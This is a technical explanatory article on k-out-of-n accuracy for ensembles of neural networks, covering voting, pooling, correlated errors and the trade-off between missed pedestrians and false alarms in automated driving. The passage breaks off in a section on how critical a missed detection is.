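# k-out-of-n accuracy for ensembles of neural networks, and its use in safety-critical detection

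## What k-out-of-n accuracy counts

In machine learning, k-out-of-n accuracy is the fraction of test inputs on which at least k of n neural networks performing the same task give the correct answer. For a group of five, 1-out-of-5 accuracy is the fraction of inputs on which at least one network is right, 3-out-of-5 accuracy is the fraction on which at least three are, and 5-out-of-5 accuracy is the fraction on which all five are. The measure comes from reliability engineering and matters most in systems whose errors can injure people, such as the camera system of an automated car, which has to detect pedestrians. In that system, k determines whether one network, most of them, or all of them must detect a pedestrian for the detection to count as a success.

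### Ensembles and their combined answers

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training adjusts these weights on labelled examples until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. Two networks trained for the same task seldom end up identical, because their weights start from different random values and developers may give them different training images or arrange their layers differently, so they make partly different mistakes. An *ensemble* is a set of such networks working on the same input, and each network is a *member*. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, points out that developers can also get differing outputs without training more networks. They can run a single trained model on several altered copies of an image, with some noise added or the pixels shifted, and treat the outputs as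 those of separate members.

An ensemble produces n answers, but the rest of the system usually needs one. A *majority vote* outputs the answer that more than half of the members gave. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports an example from software that classifies speakers in recordings of city council meetings. Three classifiers with accuracies of 84.7, 86.7 and 85.2 percent reached 87.7 percent when they voted, one percentage point more than the best single classifier. All three used the same language model and differed only in how they presented the input to it.

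When there are more than two possible answers, none may get more than half of the votes. Some researchers then take the most common answer (a plurality vote), while others count the case as a failure. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026), an audit of voting among language models, uses the stricter rule. It counts a vote as right only when more than half of the members are right, so an even split is wrong. Under this rule, a two-member ensemble can never be more accurate than its better member, because its vote is right only when both members are.

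A classification network normally outputs a probability for every class. A vote uses only each member's most probable class, whereas *pooling* adds the members' probabilities for each class and outputs the class with the highest total. Suppose three networks give "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.95, and give the remainder to "no pedestrian". The vote is two to one for "no pedestrian", but the totals are 1.80 for "pedestrian" and 1.20 for "no pedestrian", so pooling outputs "pedestrian".

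### Boxes, misses and false alarms

A pedestrian detector has a harder job than a classifier, because its output has to include a location. It produces a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. Testers compare these with the boxes that human annotators, or a driving simulator, have placed around the real pedestrians. Two boxes hardly ever coincide to the pixel, so the comparison needs a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

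$$\mathrm{IoU}(b_1,b_2)=\frac{\mathrm{area}(b_1\cap b_2)}{\mathrm{area}(b_1\cup b_2)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical ones. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), a study of detector ensembles in a driving simulator, sets the threshold for a match at 0.5. Suppose a labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a detector's box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6 and they match. If the detector's box sits 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 2,000 pixels out of 6,000, so the IoU is about 0.33 and they do not match.

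A box that matches a labelled pedestrian is a *hit* (a true positive). A labelled pedestrian without a matching box is a *miss* (a false negative), and a box without a matching pedestrian is a *false alarm* (a false positive). The box that sits 20 pixels off therefore counts as two errors, even though a car that braked for it would be braking for a real person. There is no sensible way to count places in an image with neither a pedestrian nor a box, so Nagao and Machida leave out true negatives and define a detector's accuracy as hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms.

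Computing k-out-of-n accuracy for detectors also requires deciding what counts as a single input. The simplest choice is the whole image, where a network is correct if it produces no misses and no false alarms. Nagao and Machida prefer to count each object separately, so that a detector that finds nine people out of ten gets credit for the nine.

### The definition, and a table to work by hand

Let an ensemble have n members, and let X(x) be the number of members that are correct on input x. With N test inputs, k-out-of-n accuracy is

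$$A_k=\frac{\text{number of inputs with } X(x)\ge k}{N}$$

As k increases, $A_k$ can only fall or stay the same, because an image on which at least three networks are correct is also one on which at least two are. The fraction of images on which every network is wrong is $1-A_1$.

The table below shows how five invented networks perform on ten images. Images 1 to 6 contain one pedestrian each, and images 7 to 10 contain none. To keep the example simple, each network outputs only "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" for the whole image, so there are no boxes to match. A tick marks a correct output.

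| Image | Pedestrian present | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| 2 | yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 4 |
| 3 | yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 3 |
| 4 | yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 2 |
| 5 | yes | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | 1 |
| 6 | yes | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0 |
| 7 | no | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| 8 | no | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
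| 9 | no | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 4 |
| 10 | no | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 3 |
| Accuracy | | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |

We can compute k-out-of-n accuracy from the last column alone. At least one network is correct on nine of the ten images, so $A_1$ is 0.9. At least two are correct on eight images ($A_2$ = 0.8), at least three on seven ($A_3$ = 0.7), at least four on five ($A_4$ = 0.5), and all five on three ($A_5$ = 0.3). The bottom row gives the accuracy of each network alone, which averages 0.64. A majority vote is correct when at least three networks are, so its accuracy is 0.7, which is lower than that of network 1 alone.

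Only network 5 detects the pedestrian in image 5, and it is the only network whose removal would lower the fraction of images with at least one correct answer, from 0.9 to 0.8. But it is also the least accurate of the five, no better than chance over the ten images, so someone selecting members by individual accuracy would remove it first.

### Origin in reliability engineering

Engineers have long used the same count for machines made of several parts. A chapter in McGraw Hill's operations research textbook gives each component a variable that equals 1 if the component works and 0 if it does not. A k-out-of-n system works when these variables add up to at least k. The textbook's example is a truck with eight tyres that can drive on any four once the driver has rearranged them, so the tyres form a four-out-of-eight system. When k equals n, a single failure stops the system, and engineers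 call it a series system. When k equals 1, the system is parallel and runs until every component has failed. *Cumulative Information Generating Function and Generalized Gini Functions* (2023) describes these two cases by lifetime, with a series system lasting as long as its shortest-lived component and a parallel system as long as its longest-lived one.

An ensemble whose members all process every image is an *active* parallel system, meaning that all its units run all the time. *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a standby arrangement, in which the spare stays switched off until another unit fails.

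In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) applied the scheme to neural networks while studying whether redundant networks could reduce the enormous amount of test data that automated driving requires. In their version, a component is a network, and "working" means being correct on the input at hand. They begin with the active parallel connection and illustrate it with a committee of networks that detects a pedestrian whenever at least one member does. They expect such a committee to produce more false alarms as it grows, and they introduce the general k-out-of-n system to control the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Gottschalk and Rottmann's 2022 book chapter keeps the same wording.

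NIST's models are for components that nobody repairs, so a failed part stays failed and reliability describes how long the system lasts. A neural network can be wrong on one image and right on the next, so k-out-of-n accuracy is a probability over images instead of time.

If every member fails with the same probability p, and if the failures are independent of one another, the probability that at least k members are correct follows from the binomial distribution:

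$$P(X\ge k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-p)^{j}\,p^{\,n-j}$$

Gottschalk and colleagues use this independence formula as the baseline for their experiments with real networks. For the small table, where the average failure rate is 0.36, it gives an accuracy of 0.994 for one out of five and 0.107 for five out of five. The actual values in the table are 0.9 and 0.3. The first is lower and the second higher than the formula gives because the invented networks tend to be right or wrong on the same inputs.

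The definition in the 2021 preprint contains a slip. Both the displayed event and the left-hand side of the binomial formula define success as *fewer than* n − k failures. The intended condition is clearly *at most* n − k failures, which is used in the sentence introducing the event and in the sum on the right-hand side. With five members and k = 1, "at most four failures" requires at least one correct network, whereas "fewer than four" requires at least two. With k = 5, the printed inequality requires fewer than zero failures, which is impossible, but the preprint lists a theoretical five-out-of-five accuracy of 0.24 for one of its experiments.

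### Other names for the same numbers

Researchers who combine classifiers have measured the case k = 1 for many years, mostly under the name *oracle accuracy*, after an imaginary combiner that picks a correct member whenever there is one. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017), which is about identifying a writer's first language from a text in a second one, defines oracle accuracy as one minus the probability that all classifiers are wrong, which is $A_1$. In one example from the paper, three classifiers label a Hindi speaker's text as German, Telugu and Hindi. A majority vote gives no answer, but the oracle is counted as correct. Because one of the classifiers may output the right label by chance if there are enough of them, the paper also computes a second, stricter bound.

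The oracle's accuracy can be considerably higher than that of a real vote. *Discriminating Similar Languages* (2016) combined 22 competing systems for telling closely related languages apart. The best single system reached 95.54 percent accuracy, a plurality vote of all 22 reached 96.04 percent, and the oracle reached 99.83 percent. Voting removed about a ninth of the best system's errors, while the oracle removed nearly all of them.

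*Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) calls the oracle accuracy the theoretical limit for any method that selects one classifier per input. Pooling the networks' probabilities can exceed this limit, because the total may be highest for a class that no network ranked first. Suppose the object is a cyclist, and one network gives "pedestrian" 0.5, "cyclist" 0.4 and "background" 0.1, while another gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both networks' top choices are wrong, but "cyclist" has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), which studies pairs of language models, includes such cases in its mathematics but finds their contribution negligible in practice.

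In work on software reliability, $A_1$ is called *coverage of errors*. Machida defines it as one minus the share of test samples on which every model errs, and pairs it with the *certainty of accurate prediction*, $A_n$, the share on which every model is correct. (Machida's introduction mistakenly describes coverage as the share of samples that the models cannot classify, but the formula is right.) On a standard set of handwritten digits, three models of different types had a coverage of 99.34 percent, while the best of them alone was correct on 98.91 percent. Nagao and Machida report both measures for object detectors, counting by whole images. Their first detector was correct on 68.9 percent of the images. Adding four detectors of different design raised coverage to 77.1 percent and lowered certainty to 53.2 percent.

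Gottschalk and colleagues also confuse matters by using "joint accuracy" for two different quantities, first $A_1$ and a few pages later the accuracy of the pooled answer. Their "ensemble accuracy" for a given k is the pooled accuracy of only the first k members, although it appears in the same table cell as the k-out-of-5 accuracy of all five.

### Correct answers that never leave the ensemble

$A_1$ counts the images on which at least one member is correct, but it does not measure whether the system outputs the correct answer. This is the metric's main limit, and the analogy with machines does not hold here. If one of two parallel pumps fails, the other keeps moving water even if nobody knows which one failed. If one of two networks is wrong, the other's correct answer helps only if the system acts on it, and the system has no label at that moment to show which network is correct.

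The small table shows the difference. Its $A_1$ is 0.9, and the obvious way to use a single correct network is the any-member rule, which reports a pedestrian whenever at least one member does. Of the six images with a pedestrian, the rule catches five and misses only image 6. But it gives false alarms on images 9 and 10, where the street is empty, because one network is wrong on image 9 and two are wrong on image 10. The rule is therefore right on seven of the ten images, while $A_1$ might suggest nine. The majority vote is also right on seven, with three misses and no false alarms.

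A program that always outputs "pedestrian" and another that always outputs "no pedestrian" have a perfect 1-out-of-2 accuracy, even though their outputs contain no information about the street. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) reports a similar result with trained models. It used five perceptrons, which are classifiers that can only divide the inputs along a straight line, on an artificial two-class problem with a winding boundary. At least one of the five was correct on 99.5 percent of the test points, but their majority vote was correct on only 50 percent, which is what guessing would achieve. A selector trained to judge which perceptron to rely on for each point raised accuracy to 95.5 percent, so the correct answers were recoverable in that case, but recovering them took another learned model.

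The gap is less dramatic with stronger members. Kim, who calls the oracle "not a real aggregator", tested every possible trio from 30 language models on 453 exam-style questions. In each of the 4,060 trios, the strongest model failed on some question that one of the other two got right, so $A_1$ exceeded the strongest model's accuracy. The majority vote exceeded that accuracy in 404 of the trios.

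## How single-network, majority-vote and k-out-of-n accuracy constrain one another

The single-network accuracy averaged over the n members, $a$, limits how high or low each k-out-of-n accuracy can be. For a fixed $a$, an ensemble can be more accurate at one value of k only by being less accurate at another.

### The average of the n values

For any ensemble, on any set of inputs, the n values of k-out-of-n accuracy average to $a$:

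$$\frac{A_1+A_2+\dots+A_n}{n}=a$$

The proof consists of counting the same ticks by network and then by image. In the table of ten images, the five networks have 8, 7, 6, 6 and 5 ticks, which makes 32. Counting by image gives the same total. An image with three ticks has at least one, at least two and at least three correct networks, so it is counted once in each of $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$, or three times in all. The values of $A_1$ to $A_5$ (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3) therefore add up to 32/10, or 3.2, and dividing by five gives 0.64, the average accuracy of the networks. The result holds even when the networks differ in accuracy and their errors are not independent.

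The identity also holds for real networks. Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks to recognise three-dimensional handwritten digits, each from a different viewing angle. The networks' individual accuracies were 0.70, 0.75, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.74, which average 0.75. The table compares their k-out-of-5 accuracies with the *independent benchmark*, the values the binomial formula gives for five networks of 75 percent accuracy.

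| k | Measured | Independent benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.98 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.63 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.24 | +0.15 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

The real networks lose a total of 17 points across k = 1, 2 and 3 and gain a total of 17 points across k = 4 and 5. They tend to fail on the same inputs, as do the invented networks in the table of ten images.

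The identity can also be used to check published figures. For a second experiment, on handwritten letters, the same preprint lists theoretical values of 1.00, 0.99, 0.96, 0.72 and 0.32. These average 0.80, but the preprint gives the formula's input accuracy as 92.45 percent. With that input, the formula yields 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.68. The error matters most at k = 5, where the networks reached 0.85, which is 53 points above the printed value but only 17 above the corrected one.

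### Upper and lower limits

The same bookkeeping shows how far a single $A_k$ can stray from the average. Over N inputs the members give $naN$ correct answers in total. Every input that counts towards $A_k$ uses up at least k of them, so there can be at most $naN/k$ such inputs:

$$A_k\le\min\left(1,\frac{na}{k}\right)$$

For the lower limit, suppose the correct answers fall as wastefully as possible. An input that counts towards $A_k$ can absorb at most n correct answers, and an input that does not count can absorb at most k − 1. Together they have to hold all of them, so $na\le nA_k+(k-1)(1-A_k)$, and therefore

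$$A_k\ge\frac{na-k+1}{n-k+1}$$

(or zero, if the fraction is negative). For k = 1 the lower limit is $a$, so an ensemble's 1-out-of-n accuracy is never below the average member's accuracy. For k = n the upper limit is $a$, so its n-out-of-n accuracy is never above that average.

With an odd number of members n, a majority vote between two possible answers is right exactly when at least (n + 1)/2 members are right. Setting k = (n + 1)/2 in the lower limit shows that the vote's error rate is at most 2n/(n + 1) times the members' average error rate, always less than double. If five members are each wrong on 10 percent of inputs, their majority vote can be wrong on as many as 16.7 percent.

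For three members with an accuracy of 0.6 each, the limits allow a majority-vote accuracy between 0.4 and 0.9. Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, in *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, found the same range by listing all 28 ways the correct answers can overlap when three classifiers each label six of the same ten objects correctly. The best case is called the *pattern of success* and the worst case the *pattern of failure*. The table gives both, along with a case from the middle of the list and the independent benchmark.

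| Where the correct answers fall | $A_1$ | $A_2$ (majority) | $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of success: each pair is right on three objects, nobody on one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pattern of failure: all three are right on four objects, each is right alone on two | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Middle case: all three are right on two objects, each pair on two, nobody on two | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Independent errors | 0.936 | 0.648 | 0.216 |

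In the pattern of success, nine objects get exactly two correct answers each, the minimum for a majority. In the pattern of failure, four objects get three correct answers, one more than a majority needs, and the other six get a single correct answer that the other two members outvote. But the pattern of failure is the only row with a perfect $A_1$, so the worst arrangement for a majority vote is the best one for a system that could identify the correct member.

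Of the 28 arrangements, twelve give a majority-vote accuracy above the independent value of 0.648, eleven give exactly 0.6, and five give less than 0.6. Kuncheva and colleagues note that nobody knows which arrangements are likely in practice. In *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, Ruta and Gabrys (2002) describe negatively correlated classifiers, which tend to err on different inputs, as very unlikely in real problems, so their benefits are usually unattainable.

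The way members' errors overlap also affects how many members should vote. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, considers a system that draws an odd number of members at random for each input and lets only those vote. Any such number can be best, depending on how often zero, one, two or more members are wrong together. With three members, one drawn at random is right on 60 percent of the objects in both the pattern of failure and the pattern of success. A majority vote of all three is right on 40 percent in the pattern of failure and 90 percent in the pattern of success.

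### What pairwise correlation leaves open

The usual measure of shared failure is the *error correlation*, the Pearson correlation between the error indicators of two members. A member's error indicator is 1 when the member is wrong and 0 when it is right. The error correlation is 0 if the two members fail independently and 1 if they always fail together.

For two members with the same error rate p and error correlation ρ, these two numbers settle everything, because the probability that both are wrong is

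$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

With three members, individual accuracy and pairwise error correlation no longer determine the accuracy of the majority vote. In both the pattern of failure and the middle case, any two classifiers are both right on four objects and both wrong on two, and each is right while the other is wrong on two. Every pair therefore has an error correlation of 0.17 in both cases, but the majority vote is right on 40 percent of the objects in the pattern of failure and 80 percent in the middle case.

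Kuncheva and colleagues used a different measure, Yule's Q, which also runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent classifiers. In these two cases, Q is 0.33 for every pair. On average, Q was −0.12 in the arrangements that beat independence and 0.29 in the rest, so negative dependence tends to help a vote. But the values in both groups were scattered from −1 to 1. To find the accuracy of a vote, a developer who knows the accuracy of each network and the correlation of each pair still has to count how many networks are right on each input, or assume a model that supplies the missing information.

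### Votes among more than two answers

A majority vote fails whenever at least half of the members are wrong, but a plurality vote or a pooled answer may still be correct if the wrong members disagree. Suppose five networks classify a pedestrian at the roadside. Two output "pedestrian", and the others output "cyclist", "pole" and "dog". Only two of the five are right, so the example does not count towards $A_3$, but "pedestrian" still has the most votes.

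Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, work this out for a language model that answers the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. On the same set of answers, they prove, a plurality vote is never less accurate than a majority vote. A correct answer with more than half of the votes leaves every rival with less than half, so it also wins the plurality, and this holds however the wrong answers are distributed and however strongly the errors depend on one another. (With an even number of answers, both votes break ties at random.)

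The size of the advantage depends on how the errors spread. If a member is right with probability p and otherwise picks one of the M − 1 wrong answers at random, then its chance of choosing the correct answer over one particular wrong one is

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+\frac{1-p}{M-1}}$$

For four possible answers and p = 0.5, this is 0.75. An ensemble member that is right only half the time is therefore still fairly good at choosing the truth over any single wrong answer. This advantage shrinks when one wrong answer is popular, as when every network mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian.

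Pooling the class probabilities can be even more accurate than a vote. For the three-dimensional digits, the pooled accuracy of Gottschalk and colleagues' five networks was 89 percent, while at least three networks were right on only 82 percent of the inputs. For the letters, where errors were much more strongly correlated, both figures were 92 percent. The gap was largest in a training run on the digits where an added penalty had pushed four of the five networks below 40 percent accuracy. At least three networks were right on only 22 percent of the inputs, but the pooled answer was right on 79 percent. The fifth network was still 75 percent accurate, and its confident outputs probably outweighed the less confident outputs of the others.

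Hajdu, Hajdu and colleagues, in *Generalizing the majority voting scheme to spatially constrained voting*, give a general form that covers such cases. They were interested in finding objects in images, where several correct detections may or may not lead to a correct decision. For each k they introduce a probability $p_{n,k}$ that the ensemble decides correctly when exactly k of n votes are correct. Since exactly k members are right on a share $A_k-A_{k+1}$ of the inputs (with $A_{n+1}=0$), the accuracy of the final decision is

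$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}p_{n,k}\,(A_k-A_{k+1})$$

taking $A_0$ as 1. A majority vote sets $p_{n,k}$ to 1 when k is more than half of n and to 0 otherwise. A plurality vote has values between 0 and 1 for smaller k. In an image, two correct boxes on the same pedestrian might well win against three false ones scattered over different parts of the street.

### What a k-of-n rule does in yes/no detection

If each network only reports whether a scene contains a pedestrian, all the networks that are wrong about a scene give the same answer. A *k-of-n rule* reports a pedestrian when at least k of the n networks do, so the remaining choice is the value of k. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), which is about sensors that send yes/no decisions to a central unit, calls the case k = 1 the OR rule and k = n the AND rule. Each rule needs two measures,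 the probability of a report when the signal is present and the probability of a report when it is absent, because a single accuracy figure would combine them.

Both follow from k-out-of-n accuracy, but from different values of k. In a scene with a pedestrian, a member is correct when it reports one, so the rule catches the pedestrian whenever at least k members are correct. In an empty scene, a member is correct when it stays silent. The rule stays silent as long as fewer than k members report, which means that at least n − k + 1 members have to be correct. Let $A^{+}$ denote accuracy measured on scenes with a pedestrian and $A^{-}$ accuracy measured on empty scenes. The rule then

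- catches pedestrians at the rate $A^{+}_{k}$
- stays silent in empty scenes at the rate $A^{-}_{n-k+1}$

The any-member rule (k = 1) needs at least one correct network when there is somebody on the road and all n when there is nobody, so its accuracies in the two cases are $A^{+}_1$ and $A^{-}_n$. This is why its overall accuracy in the table of ten images was lower than $A_1$. For general k, the two subscripts are k and n − k + 1. They are equal only when k = (n + 1)/2, so the majority vote is the only rule of this kind whose overall accuracy is a k-out-of-n accuracy.

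This qualifies Gottschalk and colleagues' proposal to use k to balance misses against false alarms. The proposal works if k is the number of reports the car requires, but not for k-out-of-n accuracy over all inputs, because that accuracy rises as k falls, no matter how many false alarms the corresponding rule would cause.

### Five independent detectors

Suppose each of five networks misses 10 percent of pedestrians and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of empty scenes, and suppose that all errors are independent. The binomial formula then gives the error rates of each rule. The 3-of-5 rule, for instance, misses a pedestrian when at most two networks report one:

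$$10\cdot0.9^2\cdot0.1^3+5\cdot0.9\cdot0.1^4+0.1^5=0.0086$$

| Reports required | Missed pedestrians | False alarms in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.046% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 41% | 0.00003% |

The 2-of-5, 3-of-5 and 4-of-5 rules all produce fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single network. The 1-of-5 rule nearly eliminates misses but makes false alarms several times as common, and the 5-of-5 rule does the reverse.

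The number of misses and false alarms depends on how often a pedestrian is present. If one scene in a hundred contains a pedestrian, then 10,000 scenes in a million do. The any-member rule would probably miss none of these but would give about 224,000 false alarms. The majority vote would miss 86 and give about 1,150 false alarms, and the 5-of-5 rule would miss about 4,100 and almost never give a false alarm. The 1-out-of-5 accuracy over the million scenes is 99.99996 percent, but the any-member rule is right in only 77.6 percent of them.

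### Adding correlation with the beta-binomial model

Networks do not fail independently, so a more realistic calculation needs a model of how their failures are correlated. The *beta-binomial model* is the simplest common choice. It assigns each input a probability Θ that a member gets it right. Θ may be 0.99 for a clear image and 0.2 for a dark, rainy one. Given Θ, the members succeed or fail independently. Their errors are still correlated across inputs, because a failure by one member is a sign that the input is hard and that the others are likely to fail too.

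The model draws Θ from a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, use it for redundant sensors on cars, and Yu and colleagues for repeated answers by a language model. For members of accuracy a with error correlation ρ, the parameters are

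$$\alpha=\frac{a(1-\rho)}{\rho},\qquad \beta=\frac{(1-a)(1-\rho)}{\rho}$$

and the probability that exactly j of n members are correct is

$$P(X=j)=\binom{n}{j}\frac{B(j+\alpha,\;n-j+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function. The correlation equals the variance of Θ divided by a(1 − a), so in this model it measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs.

With a = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the parameters are α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, and the probability that all five members are wrong is short enough to write out:

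$$\frac{0.1\cdot1.1\cdot2.1\cdot3.1\cdot4.1}{1\cdot2\cdot3\cdot4\cdot5}\approx0.024$$

Correlated errors raise the probability that all five members are wrong above the 0.00001 expected under independence. They also raise the probability that all five are right, from 0.59 to 0.79. The next table lists all the probabilities, with the limits that hold for any five members whose accuracies average 90 percent.

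| k | Lowest possible | Highest possible | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 1 | 0.99999 | 0.9994 | 0.976 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.991 | 0.971 | 0.916 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 1 | 0.919 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.647 | 0.790 | 0.9 |

Each column for a given ρ averages 0.9, as the identity requires. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint failure of all five members about sixty times as likely as under independence. At a correlation of 0.5, going from five to ten members only reduces the chance that everyone is wrong from 2.4 to 1.3 percent, whereas ten independent members would all fail once in ten billion inputs.

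For the detectors in the earlier example, an error correlation of 0.5 in both kinds of scene changes the error rates of every rule. Under the any-member rule, misses rise from 0.001 to 2.4 percent of pedestrians, and false alarms fall from 22.6 to 11 percent. Under the 5-of-5 rule, misses fall from 41 to 21 percent, and false alarms rise to 1.1 percent. For both rules, correlation greatly increases the lower error rate and roughly halves the higher one. The majority vote gets worse on both measures, with 8.4 percent misses and 4.1 percent false alarms, which is hardly better than a single network's 10 and 5 percent.

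*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which concerns voting among several versions of a program, measures this loss by *redundancy effectiveness*, the share of the gain expected under independence that a majority vote achieves. With five members of 90 percent accuracy, a majority vote would gain 9.1 points if the members were independent. At correlation 0.5 it gains 1.6 points, an effectiveness of 0.17, and at correlation 0.1 the effectiveness is 0.77. For the digit networks, the average member's accuracy is 0.75 and $A_3$ is 0.82, compared with 0.90 under independence, so the effectiveness is about one half.

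Yu and colleagues express the loss from correlation as an effective number of votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), for n members with correlation ρ. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more members with the same correlation cannot raise the figure above 1/ρ = 2. The formula describes the variance of the members' average vote and does not apply to $A_1$, which keeps rising slowly as members are added.

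### How far to trust the model

The beta-binomial model assumes a particular form for the higher-order dependence that pairwise correlations leave undetermined. It also treats all members as equally accurate, and it cannot produce the pattern of success, which needs negative correlation. Still, it matches the available measurements closely. Gottschalk and colleagues report an average error correlation of 0.24 for the digit networks. With that correlation and an accuracy of 0.75, the model predicts k-out-of-5 accuracies of 0.98, 0.92, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.40 for k = 1 to 5, and the measured values were 0.97, 0.92, 0.82, 0.65 and 0.39. Its predictions are just as close for the letter networks, where the correlation was 0.67. Two sets of small networks on toy images are limited evidence, but the model fits both sets, while an assumption of independence fits neither.

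A correlation coefficient that looks negligible can also greatly increase how often a majority vote fails. Berk and colleagues considered three identical sensors that each make a dangerous error once in ten million hours, combined by a majority vote that fails when at least two of them do. If the errors are independent, the vote fails at a rate of 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour. With a correlation of only 0.00001, the rate is about 3 × 10⁻¹², seven million times higher. When errors are this rare, the correlation is almost equal to the probability that one sensor fails given that another has just failed. That probability is therefore about one in a hundred thousand, whereas the unconditional probability of an error in any one measurement cycle is about one in a trillion. For correlations below 0.01, they used a different model because the beta-binomial formula became numerically unstable.

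The direction of these effects does not depend on the beta distribution. Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, simulated systems of three parts with random lifetimes and made those lifetimes dependent in three different ways. In the first model, each lifetime combined a random value specific to that part with one shared by all three. In the second, a shared event could end all three lifetimes at once, and in the third, each part had its own chance of failing from the shared event. With about ten million simulated lifetimes per setting, dependence in all three models shortened the life of the system that needs one working part and lengthened the life of the system that needs all three.

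For the system that needs two out of three parts, the effect of dependence varied with its type. Mean lifetime rose with dependence in the blended model and fell in the model where each part had its own chance of joining the shared failure. A version of the identity also holds here, since the mean lifetimes of the three systems must average to the mean lifetime of a part. If the system that needs only one part loses mean lifetime, the other two therefore gain the same amount combined.

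## The case for acting when any one network sees the pedestrian

Supporters of the any-member rule argue that missing a pedestrian is worse than a false alarm. A miss can kill someone, whereas braking for nobody usually just slows the car, although a sudden stop has dangers of its own. They add that if no network reports the pedestrian, no vote or selector that only chooses among the networks' outputs can report one either. Averaging doesn't help in a yes/no task, because if every member gives "pedestrian" a probability below one half, the average is below one half too. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the whole car. Its planning software cannot reliably avoid an obstacle that perception missed, unless it drives so cautiously that performance suffers.

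Choosing an ensemble for its majority vote does not necessarily reduce these shared misses. For three members, Kim uses an identity that gives the accuracy of the vote as

$$1-3D+2F$$

where D is the share of inputs on which two given members are both wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the share on which all three are wrong. F has a plus sign. For a given D, the vote therefore gets *better* as the members fail together more often, because their errors are then packed into fewer inputs. The pattern of failure and the middle case in the earlier table of three classifiers both have a D of 0.2, but the vote is twice as accurate in the middle case, the only one of the two with shared misses.

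### How many false alarms one miss is worth

The any-member rule differs from the 2-of-5 rule only in scenes where exactly one network reports a pedestrian. In the earlier example, each of the five detectors has 10 percent misses and 5 percent false alarms. If one scene in a hundred again contains a pedestrian and all errors are independent, a million scenes include about 4.5 in which a single network reports a real pedestrian and about 202,000 in which a single network gives a false alarm. Acting on these lone reports is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 45,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

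With an error correlation of 0.5 in both kinds of scene, the beta-binomial model gives about 269 lone reports of a real pedestrian and 44,500 lone false alarms, so the break-even ratio falls to about 166. Correlation raises the any-member rule's miss rate, which was near zero, but it also makes a lone report much more credible, since more pedestrians are now detected by only one network and false alarms tend to come from several networks at once. The detectors are invented and the calculation treats each scene as a separate event, so the ratios only show how strongly the choice of rule depends on the correlation.

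### Distance, occlusion and time

Most misses are harmless. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate each miss by the hardest braking that it would have made necessary. For a pedestrian standing in the car's path, their equations reduce to

$$a=\frac{v^2}{2(R-v\,t)}$$

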